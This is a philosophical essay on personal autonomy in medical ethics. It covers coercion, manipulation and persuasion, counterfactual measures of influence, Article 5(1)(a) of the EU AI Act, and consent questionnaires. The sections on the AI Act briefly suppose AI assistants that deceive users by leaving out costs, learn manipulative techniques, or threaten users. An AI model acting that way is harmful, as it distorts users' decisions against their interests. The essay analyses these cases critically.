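If a person's autonomy were the sum of the autonomy of their choices, it would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could take a sample of the person's choices, assess how autonomous each one was and average the results.

Pugh's counterexample is a person who values both a healthy lifestyle and becoming a gourmand, two goals that exclude each other. She keeps changing her mind about which should come first. Suppose she joins a gym in January, cancels in February to spend the money on restaurants, and goes back to steamed vegetables in March. She makes each decision intentionally, understands it well, and is not controlled by anyone. Every *a* is 1, so her average is 1, the highest possible score. But each decision undoes the one before, and she achieves neither goal. Pugh concludes that this person's autonomous choices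 do not seem to add to her global autonomy.

The third premise fails. How much a gym membership adds to her control over her life depends on what she does in February. Another woman might eat carefully all week and dine out every Saturday because she has decided that a good life has room for both. The two women could eat the same number of salads and rich dinners, and choose them equally autonomously, but only the second would be following a plan.

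On Pugh's account, the woman in the example lacks autonomy and is not just ineffective, because autonomy includes the ability to act on one's decisions. Even someone who rejects that wider definition, on the grounds that people also fail at their goals through bad luck, should see that her case is different because she defeats her own plans. Similarly, a parliament that repealed every law a month after passing it would govern very little, even if it debated each vote carefully.

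Another defense is that she left out an important choice, which goal to put first, and that her average should include a zero for it. But that choice matters only because it affects all the others, and including it for that reason means giving up the third premise.

Still, conflicting values do not by themselves make a person less autonomous. *Life as an Adjunct* criticizes traditional accounts for treating such conflicts as a personal problem that a woman must solve alone, when their causes may be structural. A mother whose employer schedules meetings when school ends may switch between work and family as often as Pugh's gourmand switches goals, but advice to make up her mind would not address the cause.

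Pugh instead asks whether people live by long-term plans of their own choosing. Plans about career and family matter more than a plan to finish a television series, because they are usually central to a person's sense of who they are. People can change their plans, even drastically, and remain autonomous, as long as they make the change autonomously and keep their plans stable long enough to pursue them. Pugh does not say how much stability is enough.

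An average also covers only the choices that people make. Bari might score very well on how she cooks and cares for her relatives, but the average would not reflect her lack of any say over whether to work or move away. Giving her a zero for each choice she isn't allowed to make would require a list of the choices a person ought to have, which a theory like Oshana's is meant to supply.

People can also lose control of their lives without anyone interfering in a particular choice. Rubel and colleagues illustrate Oshana's view with the New York City police, who stopped people in the street more than 4.4 million times between 2004 and 2012. About half of these stops included a frisk, and 98.5 percent of the frisks turned up no weapon. Any one stop was short and left most people free to go about their business. But residents, especially Black and Hispanic residents, knew that the police could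 stop them more or less arbitrarily. Knowing this affected them even on days when nobody stopped them, so adding up the stops would understate what they lost.

A greater number of autonomous choices does not always give people more control, either. Barilan (2011), in *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness*, recalls how Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. While tied up, he could not do what he wanted, but he kept to the voyage he had planned. Pugh likewise allows that giving up autonomy over one decision can be necessary for autonomy over a life. Conversely, someone might understand and freely accept every piece of advice from an AI assistant while gradually losing the ability to manage without it.

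Some philosophers would reject the idea of averaging a life. Mackenzie (2010) explains that, according to narrative theories of personal identity, a life can't be broken down into separate experiences or time-slices. On such a theory, we can't understand a decision to leave a marriage apart from the story of the marriage. This makes the third premise look doubtful for almost any important choice. But Mackenzie also warns against confusing autonomy with forming an identity through narrative. A person can have a coherent life story that somebody else wrote for them, as Martin does.

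### Whether autonomy can come and go

Dworkin has a further reason for thinking that only persons are autonomous. He finds it odd to say that someone could stop being autonomous and then become autonomous again over a short period. Pugh does not find it odd. A doctor might explain one procedure well, so that the patient consents to it autonomously, and then explain the next one so badly that her consent to it is not autonomous. Pugh points out that decision-making capacity is also specific to particular decisions.

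Both are right about the cases they have in mind. It would be strange to say that the patient stopped governing her life between the two procedures, or that nothing was wrong with her second consent. Dworkin could describe the difference between the two consents without using the word "autonomy", but his alternative, "freedom", doesn't fit. The patient didn't know what she was agreeing to the second time, but nobody restrained or threatened her.

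A person's autonomy can change quickly. A hostage loses control of their life in an afternoon, and on Oshana's view a woman could gain a good deal of autonomy on the day a court gives her access to her own money. But it takes time to find out how autonomous someone is. We would have to watch Pugh's gourmand for months to see whether she has settled on a plan.

### Which level ethics should protect

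Beauchamp thinks that medical ethics should concern itself with autonomous actions. Quante's *In defence of personal autonomy* identifies two claims behind this position. The first is that doctors can respect autonomy without the idea of an autonomous person, which Beauchamp supports with cases of careless consent and of psychiatric patients' choices. The second is that a standard based on persons would be too demanding and would have ethically unacceptable results, because many ordinary choices would fail it.

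The second claim fits Beauchamp's (2005) argument in *Who Deserves Autonomy, and Whose Autonomy Deserves Respect?* that the moral principle of respect for autonomy should constrain theories of autonomy, though not wholly determine them. We would therefore have a reason to reject a theory that left most people's everyday decisions unprotected.

Quante agrees that general ability is not enough for consent, but he distinguishes having an ability from using it. On his account, autonomous people need not have examined all their desires, as long as they could examine one if they noticed it or someone asked them about it. Quante describes a daughter who agrees to donate an organ to her father because she believes that daughters should do everything for their fathers. She absorbed this belief growing up and has never put it into words. There is some reason to doubt that she really wants to donate,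 and when her doctor encourages her to think about the belief, she cannot. Her consent might pass Beauchamp's test for actions, but Quante thinks her inability to reflect is a good reason to doubt that her consent deserves respect.

Carol, who had years to think about giving a kidney to her twin, is a useful contrast, and the doctor in Quante's example seems right to hesitate. But the inability to reflect may not be the reason. Quante also discusses a Jehovah's Witness who has never reflected on his faith and couldn't if he tried, and says we might accept this man's decision out of respect for the integrity of his personality. The daughter may be just as devoted to her belief. She differs from him because there is evidence that she wants something else, and a doctor could investigate that evidence without a theory of autonomous persons.

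Quante has a better answer to the objection that theories of autonomous persons demand too much. Beauchamp's own test requires only substantial autonomy, so a theory of persons may likewise require only substantial reflection. Beauchamp's counterexample is a housewife who wants to escape the role but reluctantly does the housework. Her acts are intentional, informed and uncontrolled, and a theory that required the absence of reluctance would wrongly classify them as nonautonomous. Quante replies that she can be willing under one description of an act and reluctant under another. She is glad to make coffee to drink with her cake, but resents making it as a sign of what society expects of women. Her reluctance makes the act somewhat less autonomous without making it nonautonomous.

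Quante concludes that respect for autonomy should cover both actions and persons. He makes autonomy of actions the default because it is easier to assess, and anyone who wants to override an autonomous action for the sake of the person's autonomy has to prove their case. This safeguard is sensible, but it doesn't protect everyone. For example, a psychiatric patient who refuses a medication and can't examine his reasons fails Quante's test for persons, and a determined doctor might be able to prove this and override his refusal.

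Autonomous choices and autonomous persons may also matter for different reasons. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, distinguishes the view that autonomy demands respect from the view that it makes people's lives go better. A doctor acts on the first view when she honors a patient's refusal of life-sustaining treatment, even though treatment would be better for the patient. That duty of respect applies most naturally to a particular decision. The benefit of autonomy is easier to see over a whole life. One badly informed purchase does a person little harm, whereas Martin may have spent twenty years in a profession he would not have chosen.

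### The voluntariness objection

Barilan objects that Beauchamp and Childress's three conditions define voluntariness, not autonomy. Well-informed, competent people do many careless and self-destructive things on purpose. Barilan thinks the idea of self-government cannot apply to someone whose life is "a chaotic chain of 'local acts'" with no rational connection between them, and calls it "botched autonomy" when competent people fail to act autonomously.

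Pugh gives this objection some support by tracing Faden and Beauchamp's conditions back to Aristotle, who held that people do not act voluntarily when they act from ignorance or when something outside them forces the act. The condition of understanding rules out ignorance, and the other two mainly rule out force. In *Making autonomy an instrument*, Racine, Kusch and colleagues (2021) use "voluntariness" more narrowly, for one of six abilities that make up autonomy. The others are self-control, information, deliberation, authenticity and enactment. On their account, Faden and Beauchamp's conditions cover information as well as voluntariness, but leave out deliberation and authenticity.

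Whether the conditions define "only" voluntariness depends partly on how much the word includes, but what Barilan would add to them matters more. In his view, autonomous people think critically about fundamental human values, are open to other people's reasons, and bring their values together into a plan of life. Someone who deliberates only about fashion and gardening is not yet autonomous. This is a demanding but intelligible description of a person, but using it to test individual choices would disqualify nearly all everyday ones, which is the kind of result Beauchamp warns about.

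The chaotic life is a good objection to the view that the three conditions explain what an autonomous person is, but it does not show that the acts in such a life are nonautonomous. Pugh's gourmand, whose goals alternate, lives a mildly chaotic life, and each of her decisions is still her own.

In practice, Barilan would let careless patients decide almost as often as Beauchamp would. He thinks that forcing competent people to stop an irrational, self-harming act offends against their dignity, though it does not violate their autonomy. He differs from Beauchamp over how much help people can expect, because he thinks others need only refrain from interfering with irrational choices, but should also actively support people disposed to autonomy. A hospital might rearrange a patient's treatment so that she could finish a book she had worked on for years, but it would not owe the same effort to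 a patient who discharged himself on a whim.

### Autonomous choices without autonomous people

Barilan calls the choices of children and mentally disabled people "self-directed" rather than autonomous. He thinks that human dignity protects these choices, but not at the expense of the person's other vital interests. The distinction matters when a patient refuses treatment, because doctors may override a merely self-directed refusal to save the patient's life, while an autonomous refusal has the same standing as anyone else's.

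Pugh holds that autonomy belongs to persons and that choices are autonomous only in a derivative sense. His view still allows nonautonomous people to make autonomous choices, because it requires only that a person be autonomous with respect to the choice in question. People who cannot form or carry out long-term plans may still be autonomous with respect to simple decisions about the present. The psychiatric patient who refuses a pill he knows and dislikes is an example.

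Pugh's position is better here because competence varies with the decision, while Barilan's category depends on sorting people into competent and incompetent. If the patient is competent to refuse this pill, his general incompetence is no reason to put his refusal in a lower class. Barilan's description fits choices beyond the person's abilities, such as a small child's refusal of an operation.

Martin's case shows that whether a choice is autonomous can still depend on the rest of a person's life. When he decides where to cut during an operation, his decision can be autonomous regardless of why he became a surgeon. But whether he chose his college courses autonomously depends on why he was becoming a surgeon, at least on Meyers's view. To judge a choice like that, we would need to know where the plan behind it came from.

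An autonomous person must make some autonomous choices. Quante says that we cannot credit people with the capacities for personal autonomy if they never use them, and that an autonomous person must have used them "significantly often". He does not say how often that is, but counting autonomous choices would not show whether someone is an autonomous person, since Pugh's gourmand could make one every day and still make no progress.

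## When an influence takes a choice away

A controlling influence takes the direction of a choice away from the person making it. Each of Taylor's three doctors leaves the patient with the same false belief, but only the one who lies controls his decision. To tell whether someone was under a controlling influence, we therefore have to examine the influence as well as the person.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

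Some influences change a person's options, and others change how the person sees them. Coercion changes the options. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, use the word for physical force, as when hospital staff hold a patient down, and for credible threats. An offer also changes the options, but a volunteer who joins a medical study only because it pays $100 has not been coerced.

Threats and offers can be hard to tell apart. A robber says "Your money or your life!", and a surgeon tells a patient, in effect, that he must have an operation or die. The usual explanation is that a threat would make someone worse off and an offer would make them better off, but this doesn't specify what to compare their situation with. DeGrazia and Millum describe a public-sector pharmacist who refuses to dispense needed medicine without a bribe. A patient who doesn't pay is no worse off than he was before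 he asked. They therefore compare a proposal with how well off the person should be. The patient should get his medicine without a bribe, so the pharmacist is threatening him. The surgeon is not responsible for the danger her patient faces, so she is making an offer. On this view, observing behavior isn't enough to identify coercion, because coercion depends on what people have a right to.

Deception changes how a person sees the options. DeGrazia and Millum define it as deliberately getting someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is untrue. A person can do this without saying anything false. A surgeon who lists infection, bleeding and pain as possible side effects, but leaves out stroke, deceives a patient who reasonably expects a full list.

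Manipulation is harder to define. For DeGrazia and Millum, one person manipulates another's motives by intentionally causing him to act on desires that he would not, on reflection, consider a good enough reason. In their example, a patient asks his doctor to send his records to a new practice. The doctor sighs, looks him in the eye and tells him how bad she feels about it, and he backs down out of guilt. She has not threatened him or lied to him. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, describes manipulation as an often covert influence that exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making. Both definitions fit this example, but only DeGrazia and Millum's depends on what the patient would think on reflection.

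Persuasion is the honest use of reasons. A man with back pain is considering surgery, and his doctor explains the evidence for surgery and for physical therapy, the side effects of the operation, and how likely the pain is to ease by itself within a couple of weeks. He decides against surgery, as she thinks he should. DeGrazia and Millum say that persuasion of this kind does not undermine a person's ability to decide and, if anything, adds to it.

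We can't judge how strong an influence was from its kind alone. People can laugh off a threat to spill water on their shoes, but hardly any parent could turn down an offer to pay for a child's otherwise unaffordable chemotherapy. Manipulation can also be too mild to take a choice away. DeGrazia and Millum imagine a man with treatable cancer who refuses chemotherapy because of the nausea and hair loss. His family tells his medical team that he is fond of a young doctor who reminds him of the daughter he never had. The team sends her in to listen to his stories, laugh at his jokes and ask why he is delaying, and he agrees to treatment because he wants to please her. DeGrazia and Millum count this as manipulation but consider his consent valid because he knew all the facts and kept all his options. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, too, he could have enough understanding and freedom for substantial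 autonomy, provided he was able to say no to her.

### Three tests of a harmful influence

The **counterfactual test** is whether the person would have chosen differently without the influence. If the patient would have changed doctors had his doctor agreed to send the records without sighing, then her sigh changed his choice.

The **endorsement test** is whether the person would accept the influence once they knew of it. Prunkl gives a well-known version by the philosopher John Christman, who holds that a decision or desire is authentic if and only if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. This is a weaker requirement than the higher-order approval that Frankfurt and Dworkin require. A shopper who has never thought about his taste for crisps does not approve of it at a higher level, but he probably would not feel alienated from it if he did think about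 it. The unfaithful spouse who wishes he were a different sort of man might well feel alienated from what he did, although most people would still call it his own choice.

Christman's requirement applies to the decision or desire, and a person can accept a decision while rejecting the influence that led to it. The man with cancer might be glad that he had chemotherapy and still resent the team for sending in the young doctor. Anyone who uses an endorsement test therefore has to say whether they are asking about the decision or the influence.

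The **process test** is whether the influence bypassed the person's understanding, either by misinforming them or by working on them without giving them anything relevant to consider. A useful sign is whether the influence would still work if the person knew exactly how it worked. The doctor could tell the man with back pain that she was listing these facts because she hoped he would avoid surgery, and the facts would matter just as much to his decision. If the sighing doctor told her patient that she was trying to make him feel guilty, the sigh would probably stop working. This sign can mislead, because some influences are hard to resist even when people know about them.

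### Where the tests disagree

| Influence | Did it change the choice? | Would the person accept it? | Did it bypass understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor's balanced facts lead a man to decide against back surgery | Yes | Yes | No |
| A surgeon lies to a man who would have agreed to the operation anyway | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A robber's threat leads a victim to hand over his wallet | Yes | No | No |
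| Martin's parents train him from childhood to become a doctor | Probably | Perhaps gladly | Largely |

The man with back pain shows why the counterfactual test isn't enough. His doctor changed his choice but also made it more autonomous, because he now knew what surgery was likely to do for him. DeGrazia and Millum make a similar point about paying research volunteers. Some guidelines warn against "undue inducement", but a sensible decision about an offer has to take the money into account, so the fact that someone would not have volunteered for free is no objection to paying her. Payment would be a problem if it led her to make a choice she would not make if she were thinking clearly, for instance because she played down the risks. The limited data DeGrazia and Millum know of do not suggest that payment has this effect.

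Accurate information does not always improve a choice. *Respect for Autonomy* describes a Navajo nurse whose father needed bypass surgery. The surgeon gave him the routine warning that he might not wake up. The father took this as almost a death sentence and never consented. If he thought the surgeon was predicting his death, the true statement left him with a false belief. But according to the researchers who reported the case, Navajo tradition holds that language can shape reality, so naming a complication may help cause it. If he refused for that reason, he was acting on the kind of belief that White would treat as part of the basis for a patient's decision. The warning influenced his choice equally either way.

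People can also make different choices when the same facts are worded differently. DeGrazia and Millum describe an experiment in which patients in a clinic waiting room watched one of two videos about angioplasty, a procedure to open blocked arteries, and said whether they would have it if their doctor advised it. One video ended by saying that 99 percent of patients have none of the complications, and the other that one patient in a hundred has them. When the procedure's only purpose was to relieve chest pain, significantly more people agreed to it after the first video. The wording influenced some of them, but the comparison does not show which group judged the risk badly. No neutral wording exists to serve as a baseline, though a doctor could give a patient both versions.

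A lie can leave a choice unchanged and still be a serious interference. Suppose the surgeon falsely tells the man with gallstones that he will die within the week, and the man would have agreed to the operation anyway because he was tired of the pain. The lie had no influence effect. But he authorized the operation on the basis of an emergency that did not exist, and he could not weigh the pain against the real risks. If he had been inclined to refuse, the lie would probably have stopped him from refusing. Beauchamp and Childress take a similar view of a physician who told a man with incurable cancer that he was "as good as you were ten years ago". They say the lie infringed respect for the man's autonomy by withholding information he *may* have needed, and they do not first ask whether he would have lived differently.

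A process test that checks only whether a person understands their situation would wrongly pass coercion. A robber's victim understands the threat, and it works because he understands it. Faden and Beauchamp avoid this result by making freedom from control a separate condition. Anyone who uses a process test also needs to check the person's options, not just their understanding.

Some influences bypass understanding without taking the choice away. In 2006 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that clinics test patients for HIV unless they declined, instead of testing only those who agreed in writing. The agency expected this to reach people who did not know they were infected, a group it later estimated at more than 236,000. A default like this works partly because many people go along with whatever happens if they do nothing. Beauchamp and Childress think it can be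 justified, and would improve it by notifying patients. That seems right, because a patient who knows about the test and can easily decline it still controls the decision.

The endorsement test would catch the lie and the robbery, since neither victim is likely to accept what happened to him. Prunkl recommends the test for AI systems because researchers cannot tell whether a system is manipulative just by watching what its users do. They also have to find out whether users endorse their decisions after a chance to reflect critically. Prunkl is right that observing behavior is not enough, but a skilled manipulator can produce the endorsement too. If someone explained to Martin how his parents had steered him into medicine, he might thank them. His acceptance would then be another result of their influence, just as an addict's approval of a craving can be a result of the addiction.

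This can happen without a manipulator. Prunkl's list of risks includes adaptive preferences, which people form by coming to want whatever is available. Someone who has come to like the films a recommendation system offers might sincerely endorse all their choices.

A defender of the endorsement test could count only reflection that the influence had not distorted. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the endorsement test depend on a process test, because we would need to know how the influence had affected the person's thinking before trusting their answer. Refusal to endorse is better evidence than endorsement, since a manipulator has no reason to produce it, although people sometimes disown a choice only because it turned out badly.

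### The influence effect

The counterfactual test has one advantage, which is that it leads to a number. Suppose that a person either chooses an option (1) or doesn't (0). Let Y(1) stand for what they would choose with the influence present, and Y(0) for what they would choose without it. Statisticians call these two quantities potential outcomes, because only one of them will actually happen. Then, for each person,

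influence effect = Y(1) − Y(0).

The effect is 1 if the influence led the person to the option, −1 if it led them away from it, and 0 if it made no difference.

The result depends on what "without the influence" means. If a person accepts a job after an AI assistant leaves out the cost of housing, researchers could compare the assistant's answer with no answer, which would measure the effect of the whole answer. Or they could compare it with the same answer plus a sentence about rents, which would measure the effect of the omission. If the person accepted because of the salary but would have declined after reading about rents, the omission changed the choice. Comparing the answer with no answer could miss this and suggest that the assistant had only informed the person.

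Suppose researchers randomly assign many people to make a decision with or without an assistant. Of those without it, 40% choose the option, compared with 55% of those with it. Because assignment was random, the two groups should be alike on average, so the unassisted group shows roughly what the assisted group would have done without the assistant. The average influence effect is therefore 55 − 40 = 15 percentage points.

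It is tempting to conclude that the assistant changed the choices of 15% of people. That would be true only if it never led anyone away from the option. Let *t* be the percentage of people it led toward the option and *s* the percentage it led away. The experiment fixes the difference between them, *t* − *s* = 15. The percentage whose choice changed is their sum:

*t* + *s* = 15 + 2*s*.

The smallest possible value of *s* is 0, which makes the total 15%. The largest is 40%, because the assistant can lead people away from the option only if they would otherwise have chosen it. The total is then 95%. The table shows the two extremes for 100 people.

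| What a person would do | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the option either way | 40 | 0 |
| Choose it only with the assistant | 15 | 55 |
| Choose it only without the assistant | 0 | 40 |
| Reject it either way | 45 | 5 |
| **Total whose choice changed** | **15** | **95** |

In both columns, 40 people choose the option without the assistant and 55 choose it with the assistant, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. An assistant that praised the option to everyone might produce results close to the left-hand column. An assistant that asked users what they cared about and advised each of them differently could move many people toward the option and many others away from it. An average effect of zero would be even less informative, because if half of each group chose the option, the assistant might have changed nobody's choice or everybody's.

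More detailed data can narrow the range. Suppose half the people had never used the product before, and the option's share rose from 0% to 30% among them but stayed at 80% among the other half. The overall figures are still 40% and 55%. None of the new users would have chosen the option unaided, so the assistant changed exactly 30% of their choices, all toward it. Among the experienced users, it could have changed up to 40% of choices, by leading as many as 20% of users away from the option and an equal share toward it. Across both groups, the assistant changed between 15% and 35% of choices.

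### Why nobody can observe the effect on one person

We can't observe the effect of an influence on one person, because we would have to see the same person make the same decision at the same moment both with the influence and without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A larger experiment doesn't solve it, because it only gives a better estimate of the average effect.

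Asking the same person twice doesn't solve the problem. Someone who decides alone on Monday and with an assistant on Tuesday has already thought about the question by Tuesday, and may want to be consistent or may have changed their mind overnight. If they decided with the assistant first, they would have to forget its advice before deciding alone. It may be reasonable to assume that nothing carries over between small repeated choices, such as which song to play next, but not between decisions about donating a kidney. Researchers could instead study a very similar person, but that person might have decided differently anyway. They could also ask people what they would have done otherwise, but the answers would be opinions about the missing outcome, subject to the usual errors of self-report.

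This matters most when someone wants to know about a particular user. Of the 55 people in 100 who chose the option with the assistant, between 15 and 55 would not have chosen it otherwise. So if one of them complains that the assistant changed their mind, the experiment implies only that the probability that they are right is between 27% and 100%. Experiments can still show that an AI assistant influences a group's choices, and by how much on average.

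### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act addresses influences of this kind. It prohibits marketing or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior. The distortion must come from "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that people take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". The ban applies only if this also causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

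The text of this provision has not changed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026, but only by adding prohibitions on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

Article 5(1)(a) is a decision-level standard, because it concerns people's ability to make an informed decision and the particular decision they take. Its list of techniques and its requirement of impaired ability belong to the process test, and the words "would not have otherwise taken" belong to the counterfactual test. It also requires significant harm, which belongs to none of the three tests because it concerns people's welfare.

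The AI Act's prohibition does not mention endorsement, so a user's later approval or anger would not change whether a system is lawful. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* comes closer to an endorsement test when it distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion. It describes manipulation as leading people to decisions they might not have made if they had been fully aware of the influences on them. This differs slightly from the counterfactual test, which compares the choice with what the person would have done without the influence. Consent also matters under the guidelines. For example, they do not count an app that teaches a language by subliminal techniques as manipulative if it is open about this and its users freely agree. But agreeing beforehand is different from endorsing an influence after learning what it did.

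The guidelines set a demanding standard for an informed decision. People must understand their options, with the risks and benefits, and also how the AI system might affect their own behavior. Faden and Beauchamp don't explicitly require a patient to understand how the surgeon's manner might affect her. The guidelines' standard for impairment is more lenient, since it excludes minor effects and requires a substantially reduced ability to decide. This resembles the threshold of substantial autonomy, but Faden and Beauchamp ask how much understanding and freedom a person has, whereas Article 5(1)(a) concerns how much an AI system has taken away. Someone who hardly understood a decision before consulting a chatbot might fall short of Faden and Beauchamp's threshold even though the chatbot had done nothing wrong.

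Nobody can observe what a person would have done without an influence, so a regulator that had to establish this for each user might never be able to prove a violation. The European Commission therefore borrows a test from consumer law. Authorities need not prove that a technique distorted anyone's behavior, as long as it is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it affects. They can consider particular individuals when the average is unhelpful, for example because a system tailors its manipulation to each user. In consumer law the average person is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, and courts decide how such a person would typically react. This test is not statistical, so a 15-point effect would be evidence of an influence but would not be enough to decide the case.

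This solution is practical but fits the wording imperfectly. The Article refers to techniques "causing" people to take a decision, and a court could decide that this requires more than a likely effect on an average person. The guidelines would not prevent that because they are not binding, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. There was little enforcement practice to draw on by early 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action over the prohibited practices.

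Intention also matters less under this law than it does to Taylor. The guidelines cover systems that learn manipulative or deceptive techniques during training without anybody intending it. They exempt a system that merely gets facts wrong occasionally, particularly if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards. The assistant that left out the cost of housing would probably be exempt if the omission was a chance error. If it had learned to leave out such costs because users then accepted more jobs, the omission could count as a deceptive technique, and the case might depend on how much harm the move did.

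Because of its harm requirement, Article 5(1)(a) permits some influences that DeGrazia and Millum would regard as at least partly wrong. The guidelines describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It bypasses its users' understanding and may well change what they do, but the prohibition does not apply because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The provision also fits plain coercion badly. If a chatbot threatened to publish a user's messages unless he paid, he would still be fully informed, like the robber's victim, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the threat impaired his ability to make an informed decision.

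The guidelines do mention some effects on a person's life over time, such as emotional dependence on companion apps and psychological harm that can build up before anyone notices it. But they treat these effects as harms that follow from distorted behavior. If someone took every sizeable decision to an honest assistant for two years and slowly lost the ability to decide alone, a regulator might find no manipulative technique and no single distorted decision.

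## Measuring a single choice with questionnaires and interviews

An experiment can show that an influence changed a group's choices, but not whether a particular patient understood what she signed or could have refused. Researchers usually find that out by questioning the person who made the choice.

Researchers have put far more work into measuring understanding than into measuring the other two conditions. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen systematic reviews of questionnaires and interviews and found no consensus on what an informed choice is or how to measure one. One of the reviews classified 179 items that researchers had used to study consent to clinical research. Of these, 156 concerned knowledge or understanding, 14 concerned capacity and 9 concerned voluntariness.

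Intention is not on that list, and it may not need a special instrument. Someone could ask the man with gallstones whether he had just agreed to surgery or to a scan.

### Understanding

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) is an interview that psychologist Thomas Grisso and psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum developed in the 1990s. The interviewer tells patients about their illness and the treatment their doctor recommends, asks them to explain it back, and then asks what they think of it and what they want to do. Each answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points.

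| Ability | What the interviewer looks for | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The patient can explain the illness, the treatment, and its benefits and risks | 0–6 |
| Appreciation | The patient accepts that this applies to them, or has a reason for doubt that isn't delusional | 0–4 |
| Reasoning | The patient compares the options and their consequences, and chooses consistently with that comparison | 0–8 |
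| Expressing a choice | The patient states a clear choice | 0–2 |

A patient might describe schizophrenia accurately but be sure that the doctors have mixed up his file with someone else's. He would score well on understanding and badly on appreciation. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, he probably lacks understanding too, because he has not grasped that the proposed treatment is for an illness he has. None of their three conditions, however, requires reasoning.

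Grisso, Appelbaum and Carolyn Hill-Fotouhi tested the interview in *The MacCAT-T* (1997) on 40 hospital patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 40 similar people from the community. Different raters' scores agreed closely, at 0.99 for understanding, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation, where 1 is perfect agreement. The patients did worse on average, but many did as well as the comparison group, so a diagnosis is a poor substitute for the interview.

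Separate scores also help locate a problem. *Why is it hard to make progress in assessing children's decision-making competence?* describes a study in which adolescents with anorexia nervosa tended to have more trouble reasoning about treatment than healthy adolescents did. Someone who had tested only their understanding of the facts could have missed this.

Such interviews take time. A related version for people joining medical research, adapted for children and adolescents, took 35 to 60 minutes, according to *because I am something special*. A hospital might spend an hour on a disputed refusal, but a screening program that invites thousands of people needs something shorter.

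Theresa Marteau, Elizabeth Dormandy and Susan Michie introduced a shorter instrument in *A measure of informed choice* (2001). They call a choice informed if the person has relevant knowledge, decides in line with their own values, and acts on the decision. They first applied the instrument to prenatal screening for Down syndrome. A woman answers eight factual questions about the test and rates her attitude to it on four scales. The researchers classify her knowledge as good or poor and her attitude as positive or negative, and record whether she has the test. Only two of the eight possible combinations count as informed choices.

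| Knowledge | Attitude to the test | If she has the test | If she declines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Positive | **Informed** | Uninformed |
| Good | Negative | Uninformed | **Informed** |
| Poor | Positive | Uninformed | Uninformed |
| Poor | Negative | Uninformed | Uninformed |

Suppose Nadia, who is sixteen weeks pregnant, answers five of the eight questions correctly. This is above the midpoint of 4.5, so her knowledge is good. She then rates the test from 1 to 7 on each attitude scale: 3 for beneficial, 2 for important, 3 for a good thing and 2 for pleasant. Totals can run from 4 to 28, and hers is 10, which is below the midpoint of 16, so her attitude is negative. But her midwife has already booked the test, and Nadia has it. Her choice is therefore uninformed. If she had given the same answers and not had the test, her choice would have been informed.

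Nadia knew just as much whether or not she had the test, so "uninformed" is an odd description of her. Her action didn't match her attitude, and the measure doesn't show why. Perhaps she felt unable to cancel the appointment, in which case her choice was not fully free. Or perhaps she dreads the test but still thinks it sensible to have it, much as a patient can intentionally consent to a scar. Faden and Beauchamp could count her choice as autonomous in the second case, since they rejected the requirement that an autonomous choice fit the person's values. Marteau and her colleagues include a similar requirement in their measure, so a woman can fail it while meeting all three of Faden and Beauchamp's conditions.

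Nadia's result also depends on the pass mark. She got 62.5% of the questions right. *Choosing between Higher and Lower Resolution Microarrays*, a study of prenatal diagnosis, adapted the measure and required five correct answers out of seven (71%). *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study, required four out of six (67%). The questions differed, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but a woman who knew as much as Nadia could pass in one study and fail in another.

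*Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching*, the plan for a trial in people with multiple sclerosis, sets the pass mark differently, at the score that the best-informed 30% of patients reached at the start. This is a reasonable way to see whether coaching improves knowledge, but it makes little sense as a standard for one patient's choice, because whether she knows enough would depend on how much the other patients know.

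In *Common methods of measuring 'informed choice' in screening participation*, Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues (2016) criticize such thresholds and the practice of treating informed choice as a yes-or-no result. If studies also reported the scores, as the multiple sclerosis researchers planned to do for knowledge, readers could see that Nadia barely passed.

The timing of a knowledge test also matters. *Informed choice about breast cancer prevention* describes a trial in which women used an online guide to two drugs that reduce the risk of breast cancer. Directly afterwards, 54% met Marteau's standard for an informed choice. Three months later only 18% did, mainly because women had forgotten what they had learned, while their attitudes had not changed. A woman who had forgotten the figures by then may well have understood them when she made her choice. Sprosen and colleagues found that the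 timing of consent studies ranged from immediately after consent to more than a year later, so some may have measured memory more than understanding.

The widely used Decisional Conflict Scale partly measures whether people feel informed. *Developing a measure of informed choice in cancer screening* reports that how informed people felt depended strongly on their attitudes, and not on what they knew about the risks and benefits. This is a reason to test knowledge with questions that have right answers, even though asking people whether they feel informed is easier.

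### Freedom from control

No factual quiz can show whether someone was free to refuse. Researchers have mostly asked people how much control they felt they had.

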